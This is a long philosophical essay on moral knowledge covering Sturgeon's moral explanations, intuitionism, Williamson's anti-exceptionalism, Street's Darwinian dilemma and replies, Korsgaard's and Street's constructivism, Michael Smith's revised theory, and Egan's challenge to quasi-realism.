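Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist realist, replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that moral facts often do explain our beliefs. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as feeding the cat, because two acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they differ in some other way. The observer would then not have condemned them. Her belief therefore depends on the wrongness of the act, much as the physicist's belief depends on the proton. Sturgeon also pointed out that people often explain actions by moral character. For example, Hitler did what he did partly because he was depraved, and we believe that he was depraved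 because of what he did.

Harman could answer that if the children had burned the cat and it had not been wrong, the observer would still have condemned them. But a sceptic about physics could similarly say that if the same trail had appeared without a proton, the physicist would still have thought there was one. We ignore this possibility because we trust our physics. Sturgeon thought we may rely on our moral views in the same way when we work out what would have been different if an act had not been wrong.

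Elizabeth Tropman rejects the demand. On Tilley's reconstruction, she argues that it makes no sense to require that a moral fact explain a moral belief unless the belief is already credible, which is what the demand calls into question. Tilley replies that the demand is about why the belief exists, and that she has given no reason to think only credible beliefs are worth explaining. This seems right. A man can wonder why his wife believes there is a burglar downstairs without finding the belief credible, and then discover that the presence of a burglar best explains it.

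If Sturgeon is right, the judge detects a property of the kind that the natural and social sciences study. McPherson (2016) describes the naturalist's moral facts this way in *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*. But the judge need not know this, just as a medieval cook could recognize water without knowing that it was H2O. According to Sturgeon, we could find out which natural facts are the moral facts only by combining our best moral theory with our best theory of everything else. The judge notices the prisoner's agony and the guard's enjoyment, but these would look the same even if wrongness depended on people's attitudes.

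### Self-evidence and moral concepts

Non-naturalists usually think that moral facts have no effects, so they cannot use Sturgeon's reply. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf raised a similar problem about numbers. If people can only know about things they are causally connected to, nobody knows any arithmetic. In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter answers that knowledge does not require such a connection. People can know that there will be a newspaper tomorrow, although tomorrow's newspaper has not yet affected anyone.

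Intuitionists think that people know basic moral truths in roughly the way they know axioms. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that a mature person who considers the claim that promises create a duty can see that it is true without needing proof. But duties can conflict, and he thought that a verdict about what someone should do on balance in a particular case was never self-evident. So on his account, a person admired for good moral judgment is more certain that cruelty counts against an act than of many of the verdicts that people admire.

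Huemer relies on what seems true to people. In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies objects by imagining a man who sees teenagers torturing a cat for fun and has the intuition that they are morally required to do it. If seemings justify beliefs, the man has some justification for this repugnant belief. Smithies finds this hard to accept and concludes that intuitions, unlike sensory perceptions, need justification themselves. An intuitionist could reply that the man's belief is justified but is not knowledge, because it is false. This reply protects the judge's knowledge, but the judge and the man would each feel that they were simply seeing the truth.

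Intuitions also don't reveal what kind of fact they are about. Torture may seem obviously wrong, but that intuition doesn't show that wrongness is non-natural. Moore needed a separate argument to conclude that goodness is non-natural. Philosophers have since offered other arguments, and *Non-Naturalistic Realism in Metaethics* mentions one that resembles an argument for the existence of numbers. Some philosophers believe in numbers because they are indispensable to science, and Enoch believes in irreducibly normative truths because they are indispensable to deliberating about what to do. A judge could find this convincing, but the argument starts from what deliberation requires rather than from the guard's act.

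In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau tie moral knowledge more closely to competence. They argue that some moral claims, which they call fixed points, are conceptual truths. One example is that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to slaughter people for recreation. On their view, anyone who fully understands the concepts in such a claim can see that it is true, and anyone who denies it has a deficient grasp of those concepts. This would explain how people know some moral truths without detecting anything. It would also help with Step 5, because a competent judge could learn from the concept of wrongness that some acts are wrong.

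Daan Evers and Bart Streumer, in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (2016), object that the proposal wrongly implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Mackie seems to have understood the word "wrong" as well as anyone. As with torture, an error theorist can accept that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need a reason to think that the concept of wrongness guarantees more than this conditional claim. They could reply that a clever theory misled Mackie about a concept he otherwise used well. That is possible, but they would first need to show that his theory is mistaken.

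Schechter mentions a related idea, that people whose beliefs were too mistaken would not be thinking about morality at all. He thinks that even if this is true, people can be very mistaken and still be thinking about morality, because some past and present communities have had badly mistaken moral beliefs.

### Deducing that an act is wrong

Smithies offers an account that requires no special moral evidence. When you see the teenagers torturing the cat, you can reason as follows:

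- Those teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun.
- So they are doing something wrong.

The premise is not a moral claim, or at least it need not be, since you could replace "torturing" with "deliberately inflicting suffering on". Most philosophers accept Hume's Law, the principle that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from a non-moral premise alone. Smithies rejects it on the basis of three assumptions: there are some moral facts, each is necessitated by some non-moral fact, and people know some of those non-moral facts. If what the teenagers are doing is wrong, it could not have been the same in every non-moral respect without being wrong. The premise therefore entails the conclusion, and someone who competently deduces a conclusion from a premise they know comes to know the conclusion.

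This account has the advantage of stopping a regress. If people could deduce moral conclusions only from moral premises, they would need to know those premises too. The chain of deductions would go on forever, go in a circle, or end in a moral claim that somebody knew without inference. Smithies ends the chain in ordinary facts about cats and teenagers. He can also explain why you would lose your moral knowledge if a trustworthy person told you, falsely, that the teenagers were acting in a play.

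You do not need a general principle to know that an act is wrong, either. A witness to a murder may know that it was wrong without being able to say how it differs from every permissible killing. Smithies thinks people can learn principles afterwards by the same method. They suppose that someone tortures a cat for fun, deduce that this person acts wrongly, and conclude that anyone who tortured a cat for fun would act wrongly.

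However, a necessary connection between two facts does not guarantee that someone can deduce one from the other. If a glass contains water, it must contain H2O, but a medieval cook could not have deduced this by looking at it. Smithies recognises that the entailment might be of the wrong kind, so much depends on what makes a deduction competent. An error theorist can know everything about the cat and refuse to draw the conclusion. If the difference between her and the judge is that the judge can tell which acts are wrong, the account presupposes the skill it was supposed to explain.

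### Recognising wrongness

Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, thinks the ability to tell right from wrong is basic and not at all odd. People can recognise giraffes, types of furniture, and rude or hostile behaviour without reasoning step by step, and an expert chess player can see that Black is winning. In the same way, a person with ordinary psychological competence can see that a kick was deliberate, and a morally competent person can see that it was wrong.

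Some philosophers insist that people must infer that something is wrong from a principle of the form "Whatever is D is wrong", where D is some non-moral description. Williamson asks how people could know the principle. The most basic way to check it is to suppose that something is D and judge whether it is wrong, which requires the same ability to recognise wrongness that the principle was meant to replace.

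Williamson assumes that there are moral truths and asks only whether they are especially hard to know. One reason to think so is that you would have approved of slavery if you had grown up in a society that accepted it. But you would also have believed that the earth was flat if you had been raised to believe it, and you still know that it is round. According to Williamson, knowledge requires only that you avoid error in similar cases, and a society of convinced slave owners is too different from ours to matter. This reply works less well for someone born into a slave-owning family who came to oppose slavery after a chance conversation, since that person could easily have gone on approving of it.

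Williamson also suggests that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it, and that the best interpretation of moral words is the one on which their users know the most. If so, it is no accident that many of our moral beliefs are true. But this makes large-scale moral error harder to understand. Schechter excludes from realism any view on which every coherent practice of calling acts "right" and "wrong" has its own pair of properties that fit it perfectly. On such a view, nobody could be badly mistaken, and moral knowledge would be too easy to explain.

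In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), Williamson assumes that moral words need no special theory of meaning. This assumption is neutral between realism and anti-realism, but he thinks the best-developed theories of meaning encourage realism because they explain what sentences mean by saying when they are true. In the theory he favours, two sentences state the same fact if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. So if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is the same as the fact that 7 is prime. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". The difference between the two sentences lies in how people think, not in what the sentences are about, which is why a mathematician can't learn ethics by factorising numbers.

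It follows that this moral fact is objective, since 7 would be prime whatever anyone's attitudes were. But the judge could not reach this conclusion by thinking about the guard. The conclusion depends on a disputed theory of facts, which philosophers who think that facts have a finer structure will reject.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that this sort of realism is true but thinks it gives realists less than they wanted. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we should not by the standards of another community, which has its own counterpart of "ought". Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. Learning that it is more rational to do what we ought to do would not help, because the other community will have its own counterpart of "rational". This is a problem for anyone who hoped that knowing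 the moral facts would settle what to do. Whether it is a problem for Williamson depends on whether moral facts were supposed to do that.

Someone might even know a moral verdict without knowing that there is a moral standard behind it. *Might moral epistemologists be asking the wrong questions?* gives the example of John, who assumes for the sake of argument that somebody ate the cookies. He has watched Bill all day, so he knows that it wasn't Bill who ate them, although he does not know that anyone did. If moral verdicts similarly presuppose that there is a moral standard, a person could know that killing is usually wrong while only accepting, and not knowing, that there is such a standard. One could object that John knows only that Bill didn't eat any cookies. Likewise, the person might know only that killing ranks low by a certain standard, which an error theorist could know as well.

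### The Darwinian dilemma

Schechter thinks that most arguments against moral knowledge fail because they rely on doubtful requirements for knowledge. The challenge he takes most seriously is to explain why our moral beliefs are true more often than chance would predict. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot do this. Her argument concerns all judgements about value and reasons, but for morality it runs:

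1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our moral judgements.
2. If moral facts are objective, then either this influence has nothing to do with them, or natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect them.
3. If the influence has nothing to do with them, our moral judgements are probably mostly false, unless there has been an extraordinary coincidence.
4. Natural selection did not favour ancestors for detecting objective moral facts, because a different hypothesis explains our judgements better.
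5. So if moral facts are objective, our moral judgements are probably mostly false, unless there has been an extraordinary coincidence.

Street finds it far-fetched that most of our judgements are false, so she concludes that moral facts are not objective.

In support of the first premise, she points out that people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite convictions would have left few descendants. She thinks natural selection acted on older tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it, and that these later influenced people's judgements once they could reflect and talk. She does not think that genes contain moral principles. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different views about infanticide.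 Street admits that the details are speculative.

She compares the situation in the third premise to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One might reply that people can reflect on their values, as a sailor can use a compass. Street answers that they can assess some of their moral judgements only by relying on other moral judgements. If evolution has distorted all of them, reflection is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

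Williamson is more hopeful about reflection. A leopard that values catching an impala is not mistaken, because the catch is good for the leopard whatever anyone thinks. He thinks people could start with such local values and gradually remove the bias from them, as scientists started with a limited view of the physical world and went much further than anyone could reasonably have expected. But scientists could test their theories against observations that did not depend on those theories, and Street would ask what provides such a test in ethics.

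The fourth premise compares two hypotheses. On the first, our ancestors did better because they grasped moral truths. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but irreducible moral facts cannot physically harm anyone, so it is less clear how grasping them would help. On Street's rival hypothesis, moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex links a hot surface to pulling one's hand away. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and more of those children survived. This explanation is simpler, since it does not mention moral truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, even though many of us now think this is wrong. Artiga (2015), however, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the first hypothesis are flawed.

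Naturalists seem better placed, because natural facts can affect survival. Street replies that naturalists still have to find out *which* natural facts are the moral ones, and that Sturgeon's method relies on our existing moral judgements. If evolution has led us to track natural facts that are not the moral ones, the method will not reveal the mistake. It is also hard to see how our ancestors could have benefited from knowing something as obscure as which natural property goodness is.

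If moral truths depend on what follows from our values, as constructivists hold, and evolution influenced those values, it is not surprising that our moral judgements are often true. This is a reason to reject Step 4. But constructivists must then accept that creatures with a lion's values might be right, by their own standards, to kill each other's infants.

### Survival as a third factor

Schechter describes a reply by Enoch, who denies that realists have only the two options in Street's second premise. Natural selection need not have favoured anyone for detecting moral facts. The judgements it favoured could still match those facts because both are connected to a third thing, which Enoch suggests is survival.

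Imagine a mother who judges that she ought to pull her son out of a river. Natural selection favoured judgements like hers because the children of people who made them were more likely to live. Her judgement is true because her son's life is worth saving. Its truth did not cause natural selection to favour it, and natural selection did not make it true. In general terms:

1. Survival is good.
2. So acts that promote survival are good, at least in that respect.
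3. Natural selection favoured people who judged such acts to be good, because they tended to perform them and survived.
4. So the judgements that natural selection favoured tend to be true.

The match between our moral judgements and the moral facts does not have to be perfect. Hostility to outsiders may also have helped some of our ancestors to survive, and Enoch can say that people have to correct judgements that favour such hostility by reflection. They can do so if enough of the other judgements they rely on are true. Schechter's definition of reliability requires only that our moral views be much closer to the truth than a randomly chosen coherent set of views would probably be.

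It may still seem lucky that survival turned out to be good. A more serious worry is that the first premise is a moral claim that natural selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true.

### May we use moral premises?

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes a planet whose inhabitants are much like us but never enter certain large forests. When visitors from Earth ask why, the inhabitants say the forests are forbidden and seem surprised by the question. Scientists find deposits of lead there and work out that it was once radioactive thorium. Ancestors who stayed away passed on fewer mutations, and their descendants inherited a powerful sense that they must not go in.

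Koon thinks that once the inhabitants learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that entering the forests is objectively wrong. Yet they could copy Enoch's reply and argue that staying out of the forests is good, that evolution favoured people who judged it to be good, and that their judgements about the forests therefore tend to be true. This argument seems unlikely to reassure anyone who had begun to have doubts.

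Koon argues that people who get evidence that one of their faculties is unreliable must assess that evidence without relying on that faculty. Someone who has taken a drug that impairs arithmetic cannot show that her arithmetic is still reliable by doing sums and judging her answers correct. If the same rule applies to morality, realists cannot rely on the premise that survival is good. We have good reason to think that our moral sense evolved mainly to help people cooperate, not to detect objective truths, and according to Koon we have no other faculty to check it with. He concludes that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

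Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), accepts that people should respond to independent evidence that they are mistaken, but she denies that evolution provides any. She argues that we can't tell that evolution has led us away from the moral truth without some idea of what is right and wrong, just as we can't tell that the wind has blown a boat off its course to Bermuda without some idea of where Bermuda is. If we set aside every moral belief, then for all we know morality is about survival and cooperation, and evolution led us straight to it.

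A debunker could reply that we have no independent reason to think we are *right* either. Vavova answers that demanding such a reason is asking too much. If we set aside everything we have learned by perception, we have no reason left to think perception is reliable, but most of us don't conclude that we should stop trusting our eyes.

Koon's argument is meant to avoid this result by requiring independent support only for a faculty whose history gives us reason to doubt it. Vision needs no such support, since animals that saw accurately were better at finding food and avoiding predators. But biologists relied on vision to learn this, by looking at animals and fossils. If they may use vision to show that its history is reassuring, Enoch will ask why he may not use a moral premise to show the same about moral judgement. Koon can answer that only the moral sense seems to have evolved for a purpose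 other than truth. Vavova would reply that this gives us reason to suspect error only if we already know that the purpose and the truth diverge.

The inhabitants of Koon's planet could also use Vavova's argument to say that once they set aside all their beliefs about what is forbidden, they cannot tell whether evolution misled them. Most readers will presumably still think the inhabitants are wrong about the forests. But perhaps readers think so because they bring their own moral views to the story, including the view that an act that harms nobody needs some other feature to make it wrong. If so, the example does not show what people should think when they have no moral views to rely on.

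Clarke-Doane took a different approach in his earlier work on debunking, including *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He argues that learning where our beliefs came from can undermine them only by giving us reason to doubt that they are sensitive or that they are safe. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false, and safe if we could not easily have had a false belief about the matter. Philosophers usually treat basic moral truths as necessary. On the standard theory of conditionals, any claim about what would have been so if a necessary truth had been false is trivially true, so our beliefs in such truths are trivially sensitive. And if evolution made it almost inevitable that people would condemn torture, we could not easily have believed anything else. Surprisingly, then, a stronger evolutionary explanation makes a belief safer, provided the belief is true.

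That last condition limits how far the argument can reassure anyone. If it were a necessary truth that nobody may enter forests of a certain kind, the inhabitants' belief in it would also be safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane's argument can explain why the history of a trusted moral belief doesn't undermine it, but anyone unsure whether to trust the belief has to decide that before using the argument.

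If moral premises are allowed, a competent judge can use them to defend their own reliability. The judge can reason that suffering is bad, that evolution and a decent upbringing produced an aversion to causing it, and that verdicts based on this aversion therefore tend to be true. But a judge from a species with a lion's values could defend its verdicts about killing infants in the same way, and would find the argument just as reassuring. If moral premises are not allowed, no number of good verdicts can show that the judge is reliable. The judge is then like a person who has to defend their eyesight without relying on anything they have ever seen, and we do not usually think that such a person should stop trusting their eyes.

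## Verified value and endorsed value

If a judge with a lion's values can defend killing infants as confidently as a human judge can condemn it, then it seems that people can endorse a value as carefully as possible and still be wrong. Realists accept this, but constructivists think that once people have reflected enough on a value, there is no further fact about it for them to get wrong.

### Four conditions a value can be in

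Suppose the judge who condemned the guard also thinks that animal suffering matters, meaning that a pig's pain is in itself a reason not to cause it. Her value might be in any of these conditions:

1. She holds it now. She has just seen a film about a pig farm and is horrified, but by Sunday she may be eating bacon again.
2. She holds it after reflection. She has read about how pigs feel pain, asked herself whether she would care as much about an uglier animal, and remembered that she objects to people kicking dogs. She still thinks that the pig's pain matters.
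3. Everyone who reflects holds it. Farmers, butchers and philosophers have gone through the same process and reached the same conclusion.
4. A check that could have gone against the value has shown it to be correct.

Reflection is already a check of some kind, because the judge might have discovered that she only liked the pig's face. What she has learned by passing it is that her concern fits the facts about pigs and the rest of what she values. Whether she has also learned that the pig's pain really matters depends on what would make that true. The views differ most clearly about the case in which everyone agrees:

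| View | If everyone who reflected agreed, would that show that animal suffering matters? |
|---|---|
| Error theory | No. They would all be mistaken |
| Realism | Not by itself. Their agreement might be evidence, but they could all have missed the truth |
| Quasi-realism | Not by itself. A pig's pain matters because of what it is like for the pig, not because people agree about it |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | Yes, if they agree because anyone who acts for reasons is committed to the value |
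| Street's constructivism | Yes, for each of them, if the value follows from that person's other values |

### Reflective endorsement

Constructivists differ in how much they try to construct. Markovits and Walden (2018) distinguish those who hope to build all normative facts out of non-normative materials from those who take some normative facts for granted and build others from them. John Rawls took the second approach. He asked which principles of justice people would choose in a fair situation, so he had to assume what made the situation fair. Korsgaard and Street pursue the first, more ambitious approach.

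In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from their impulses. Someone who wants to hit a colleague can ask whether this desire is a reason to do it. If she endorses the desire on reflection, she has a reason, and if she can't endorse it, she doesn't. Her reflection does not detect a reason that was already there. Korsgaard then argues that everyone who reflects in this way is committed to morality:

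1. People who can step back from their impulses need reasons in order to act.
2. They find reasons in their conceptions of themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a friend.
3. These roles can give them reasons only because human beings need some such conception of themselves in order to act at all.
4. So anyone who treats anything as a reason must value their own humanity, by which Korsgaard means this capacity to choose reflectively.
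5. Reasons are public, in that people can share them and make claims on each other with them.
6. So anyone who treats anything as a reason must value the humanity of others too.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could endorse his way of life on reflection and feel bound by its code to kill someone. Korsgaard answered that the code does give him obligations of a sort. But she argued that if he kept asking why he should be loyal and strong, he would find that the answer depended on the value of humanity, and this would commit him to leaving the Mafia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on constructivism notes that for Kantians like her, reasons to be moral do not come from people's interests or desires.

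Pigs cannot choose reflectively, so it is not obvious how this argument applies to them. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that when people treat what is good for them as worth pursuing, they value both their rationality and themselves as creatures for whom life can go well or badly. A pig is such a creature too. If she is right, a farmer who cares about his own toothache is already committed to thinking that a pig's pain matters. He can verify this by examining only what he must value in order to act.

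Most critics accept that people need reasons to act but object to the later steps. The farmer may have to treat his own toothache as important, but it is harder to show that he contradicts himself if he ignores everyone else's. The publicity of reasons is supposed to show this. But the farmer can understand that the pig's pain is bad for the pig, and even that the pig has an interest in his stopping, without thinking that this gives *him* any reason to stop.

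### What follows from a person's own values

Street agrees with Korsgaard that values are not there to be detected, but she doubts that anyone's values follow merely from being able to act for reasons. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she argues that a person's reasons depend on their other values. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a commentary on the article, explains that someone has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other normative judgements.

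If Street specified the scrutiny by adding rules about what people ought to believe, she would need another theory to explain those rules, so she appeals instead to what valuing something involves. Suppose a man says he has overwhelming reason to catch the last train home, and knows he can catch it only by leaving now, but sees no reason whatever to leave now. On her view, he doesn't value catching the train in the way he says he does, rather than being mistaken about reasons. Connections of this kind, together with the facts, determine what someone's values commit them to.

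The judge can use her other values to check her concern for pigs. She thinks it is wrong to kick a dog for fun because it hurts the dog, and she learns that pigs feel pain in much the same way. If nothing else she values explains why a dog's pain should count and a pig's should not, her concern for pigs passes the check. The check could have gone against her, because if she had discovered that she objects to kicking dogs only because it upsets their owners, her other values would have supported her concern for pigs much less.

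Street can distinguish what someone values now from what they have reason to value, and people can be wrong about their reasons. On her theory, though, a value is correct for a person if they would endorse it were their values fully coherent, so a value that passes this test cannot turn out to be incorrect for them. In practice nobody completes the test, because people have too many values to compare and do not know all the relevant facts.

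Incoherent values create a further problem. Suppose the judge thinks it is wrong to cause great pain for a small pleasure. She also thinks that bacon is a small pleasure and that producing it causes great pain, but she sees nothing wrong with paying someone to produce it. She has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but coherence alone does not determine which. A constructivist can say that she should keep the values she holds most deeply. But if two incompatible values are equally deep, there may be no fact about which one she has reason to keep, and reflection can't verify either.

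### The coherent Caligula

The harder problem for Street concerns people whose values are perfectly coherent. Gibbard invented a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, including what his victims feel, and has no other values that conflict with torturing them. If a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, he has reason to torture people and no reason not to.

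Korsgaard would deny that he is coherent, because on her view he must value his own humanity and therefore that of his victims. Street does not think this argument works, so she accepts the consequence. In a 2009 article about such characters, she argues that the consequence seems outrageous mainly because we fail to imagine them properly. We picture a human sadist, who probably also wants loyalty, admiration or peace of mind, and whose cruelty probably conflicts with some of these. Someone whose values all supported torture would be more like an alien than any Roman emperor.

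She can also point out that his reason to torture people does not give anyone else a reason to let him. The judge's values still give her excellent reasons to stop him and lock him up, and she can accurately call him cruel. But she cannot say that he has overlooked a reason. That might seem a small loss, since he would not listen to her anyway.

The judge verifies her opposition to torture by checking it against the rest of her values. But Caligula verifies his enthusiasm for torture in the same way. Street can say that both checks are reliable because one is about the judge's reasons and the other is about Caligula's. Some philosophers sympathetic to constructivism add that the two can still genuinely disagree, because people assess each other's claims about reasons from their own standpoints. Even so, the judge learns only that torture conflicts with her values, which Caligula could already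 have worked out.

A similar objection concerns people who don't care. If someone walks past a child drowning in a pond, and nothing in their values implies that they should help, then on Street's view they have no reason to help. Most people think the child's danger is reason enough, just as most people who think a pig's pain matters do not think it matters only for those who already care about dogs.

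If the intuition about Caligula is right, a value can survive all the reflection its holder is capable of and still be incorrect. Realists can easily accept this. Quasi-realists can too, since they can disapprove of torture whatever the torturer's values are. A constructivist who shares the intuition has to show that coherent people could not end up with values like Caligula's.

### Would everyone converge?

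Michael Smith tried to show something like this in *The Moral Problem* (1994), though he calls his theory a dispositional theory of value. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he restates the theory and explains why he now thinks his defence of it failed.

According to the original account, something is desirable in itself if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Smith thought people are open to such criticism if they are ignorant or mistaken about how to get what they want, or if their desires do not form a coherent and unified set. Following Bernard Williams, he added that they are also open to it if they don't want something they would want if they imagined it vividly. So a man who has never wanted pigs to have more room, but would if he vividly imagined life in a narrow crate, is open to criticism for not wanting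 it already.

People could pass all these tests and still want different things. If what is desirable then differed from person to person, the result would be relativism. Smith wanted to avoid this, so he required everyone's desires to converge. He thought agreement among actual people would not be enough. Even if everybody who ever lived wanted only as much pleasure as possible, this would be an accident, and in another possible world everyone might want something else. Smith therefore required convergence among all *possible* beings whose desires were immune to criticism.

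This is a much stronger condition than agreement among all the farmers, butchers and philosophers. If a coherent Caligula is even possible, and his desires are not open to reasoned criticism, then freedom from torture is not desirable in Smith's sense.

Smith hoped that argument would lead people to agree. When rational people change their minds about what is desirable, their desires tend to change too, and he expected their beliefs about what is desirable to converge as religious thinking lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. He no longer thinks this is enough. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian named Shinger and a contractualist named Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs and desires.

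If ideal reasoners converge, then when reasoners disagree, at least one of them must fall short of the ideal. Smith can't say that it is whoever started from premises that don't lead to knowledge of what is desirable. On his account, what is desirable depends on where ideal reasoners end up, so he needs to identify the ideal reasoners first. In 1994 he suggested that people who reason badly show group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what either of these is without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. He concludes that the attempt to vindicate morality at the end of his book was "a failure".

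### Smith's revision

Smith's new argument starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of goodness, rather than from anyone's moral opinions. A parasite lives off its host, so a better parasite is one that does this more successfully. Smith thinks "agent" is also such a kind. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs. The best agents *robustly* do what they have most reason to do, meaning they would also do it in a wide range of other circumstances.

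He then asks what could prevent an agent from doing this. People can be weak-willed, so an ideal agent needs self-control. They can also want something today that will ruin their plans for next year, and other people can get in their way. A Humean, who thinks desires can be criticized only for faults such as incoherence, has to suppose that ideal agents are lucky. Their desires at different times happen to fit together, and the people around them want compatible things, are too weak to interfere or live too far away. If their luck changed, these agents would often fail.

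Smith thinks that agents would be less vulnerable if they all had two strong desires, one that everyone be able to acquire knowledge and satisfy their desires, and one not to interfere with anyone doing so. He proposes that an agent who lacks these desires is open to reasoned criticism. Such an agent can use self-control to act as if he had them, and so can everyone around him. Smith prefers this theory to the Humean one because it makes ideal agents more robust, and both mention only natural facts. It implies that all reflective agents have reasons to help others and not interfere with them, and that even a perfectly coherent Caligula would be a defective agent.

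The theory may also protect the pig. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents because they have simple desires and beliefs that explain their behaviour, though he thinks they are not sophisticated enough to have reasons in the sense that matters for morality. If an ideal agent wants not to interfere with *any* agent, locking a pig in a crate where it can't turn round requires a justification. The shark's desire to eat a swimmer isn't protected, because the ideal agent respects only desires that can be satisfied without interfering with others.

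If this argument worked, it would come closer to verifying a value than reflection does, because it would not depend on what the person checking already cared about. But Caligula's safety depends much more on other people's desire not to interfere with him than on his own desire not to interfere with them. Smith's comparison may show that all agents would be more secure if they all had these desires, but it does not follow that lacking them makes one agent worse at being an agent. Smith avoids this problem by making it part of the standard that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but Caligula could fairly ask why he should be judged by a standard for a world he doesn't live in.

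He could also ask why he should care about being a good agent. Enoch put this question to Korsgaard and others in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aims that are supposed to come with agency. Defenders of such theories reply that nobody can stop being an agent, since even deciding to stop would be an action. But we don't think a tapeworm has a reason to be a better parasite just because it can't stop being one.

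### When everyone agrees

Suppose everyone who reflected did come to agree about some value. A fictional dialogue gives an argument that this would still not establish a fact independent of the people who agree. Bob, a realist, has built a superintelligent AI and asks it to do the most good. The AI offers to work out what he would value if he had plenty of time to think and could question the best philosophers in history. Bob declines because he might be biased. He wants the AI to do what is objectively good, whatever he or anyone else would think of it.

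The AI replies that Bob's request does not give it enough guidance. Realists such as Derek Parfit like to use undisputed examples, such as the claim that people have a reason to want to avoid agony. The AI agrees that this is true in some sense, but points out that avoiding agony is automatically in people's interests, so a subjectivist would expect them all to endorse it by their own lights. If Bob instead chooses a disputed example, such as whether there is a reason to create new happy people, the AI does not see what it would mean for one side to be right. Bob suggests that the true morality may become self-evident once people know enough. The AI expects that experts would still have to make judgement calls and would make different ones.

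The argument about undisputed examples is sound but limited. If subjectivism and realism both predict that everyone will agree, then the agreement favours neither. The AI therefore needs its other argument, about disputed examples, to show that Bob's idea of objective goodness is empty. A non-naturalist will answer that the two sides disagree about whether there is a reason to create happy people, and that this question can have an answer even if nobody can restate it in other words.

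Agreement about pigs would also be more interesting than agreement about agony, because self-interest would not explain it. People have an interest in avoiding their own agony, but a farmer has no such interest in sparing his pigs and may lose money by it. If farmers all came to agree on reflection that a pig's pain matters, sympathy might explain their agreement, and evolution and upbringing might explain the sympathy. So realists would still have to show that the agreement was a response to a moral fact, as they do for the existing agreement about torture.

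### Can people doubt their own deepest values?

Bob worries that he could be wrong even after ideal reflection. A realist can easily make sense of this worry, because on a realist view the moral facts don't depend on Bob's outlook. Quasi-realists also want to make sense of it, but Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that they can't.

Blackburn explains doubt in the same way as he explains claims to knowledge, by reference to improvements in someone's outlook. If the judge says that she may be wrong about pigs, she is worried that such an improvement would change her mind. Egan grants that this explains a great deal of ordinary moral doubt. But some of her beliefs may be stable, which means that no change she would regard as an improvement would lead her to give them up. A mistake in a stable belief would be a fundamental error. Suppose that the judge is a quasi-realist.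 Egan's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. For the judge to think that a moral belief of hers is mistaken is for her to think that she would give it up if her outlook improved.
2. She would not give up a stable belief if her outlook improved.
3. So she cannot coherently think that a stable belief of hers is mistaken.
4. But she can think that other people's stable beliefs are mistaken, as Caligula's are about torture.
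5. So she must think that she is immune to a kind of error that other people can make.

It would be strange to be entitled to this just by accepting a theory of moral judgement. The judge has no reason to think her upbringing was better than everyone else's, and she can see that many people's deepest convictions have been false.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had misread him. He had offered an account of what people do when they *judge* that someone has made a moral mistake, not of what it is for someone to *be* mistaken. He never said that stable beliefs are true, so the person judging need not infer that her own stable beliefs are true. An improvement is also not the same as a change she would regard as one. She can fear that her standards for improvement are so bad that she would reject the changes she most needs.

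This answers part of the objection, because a smug person's stable beliefs might not survive a *real* improvement. But Egan's supporters can redefine a stable belief as one that would survive every real improvement, whether or not its holder would welcome it. On Blackburn's account, worrying that such a belief is mistaken would mean worrying that an improvement would remove a belief that no improvement would remove. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that the challenge arises again even if we consider only judgements about error, as Blackburn wanted.

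The quasi-realist could give up Blackburn's account of doubt. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), objects that Egan treats it as the only account, so that its failure would refute quasi-realism. When the judge doubts her view, she might just be less than fully confident in it, without having any improvement in mind. Quasi-realists who say this must explain what confidence is if moral judgements are at bottom attitudes. Being unsure whether a pig's pain matters a great deal is different from being sure that it matters a little, but both could look like a lukewarm attitude to pigs.

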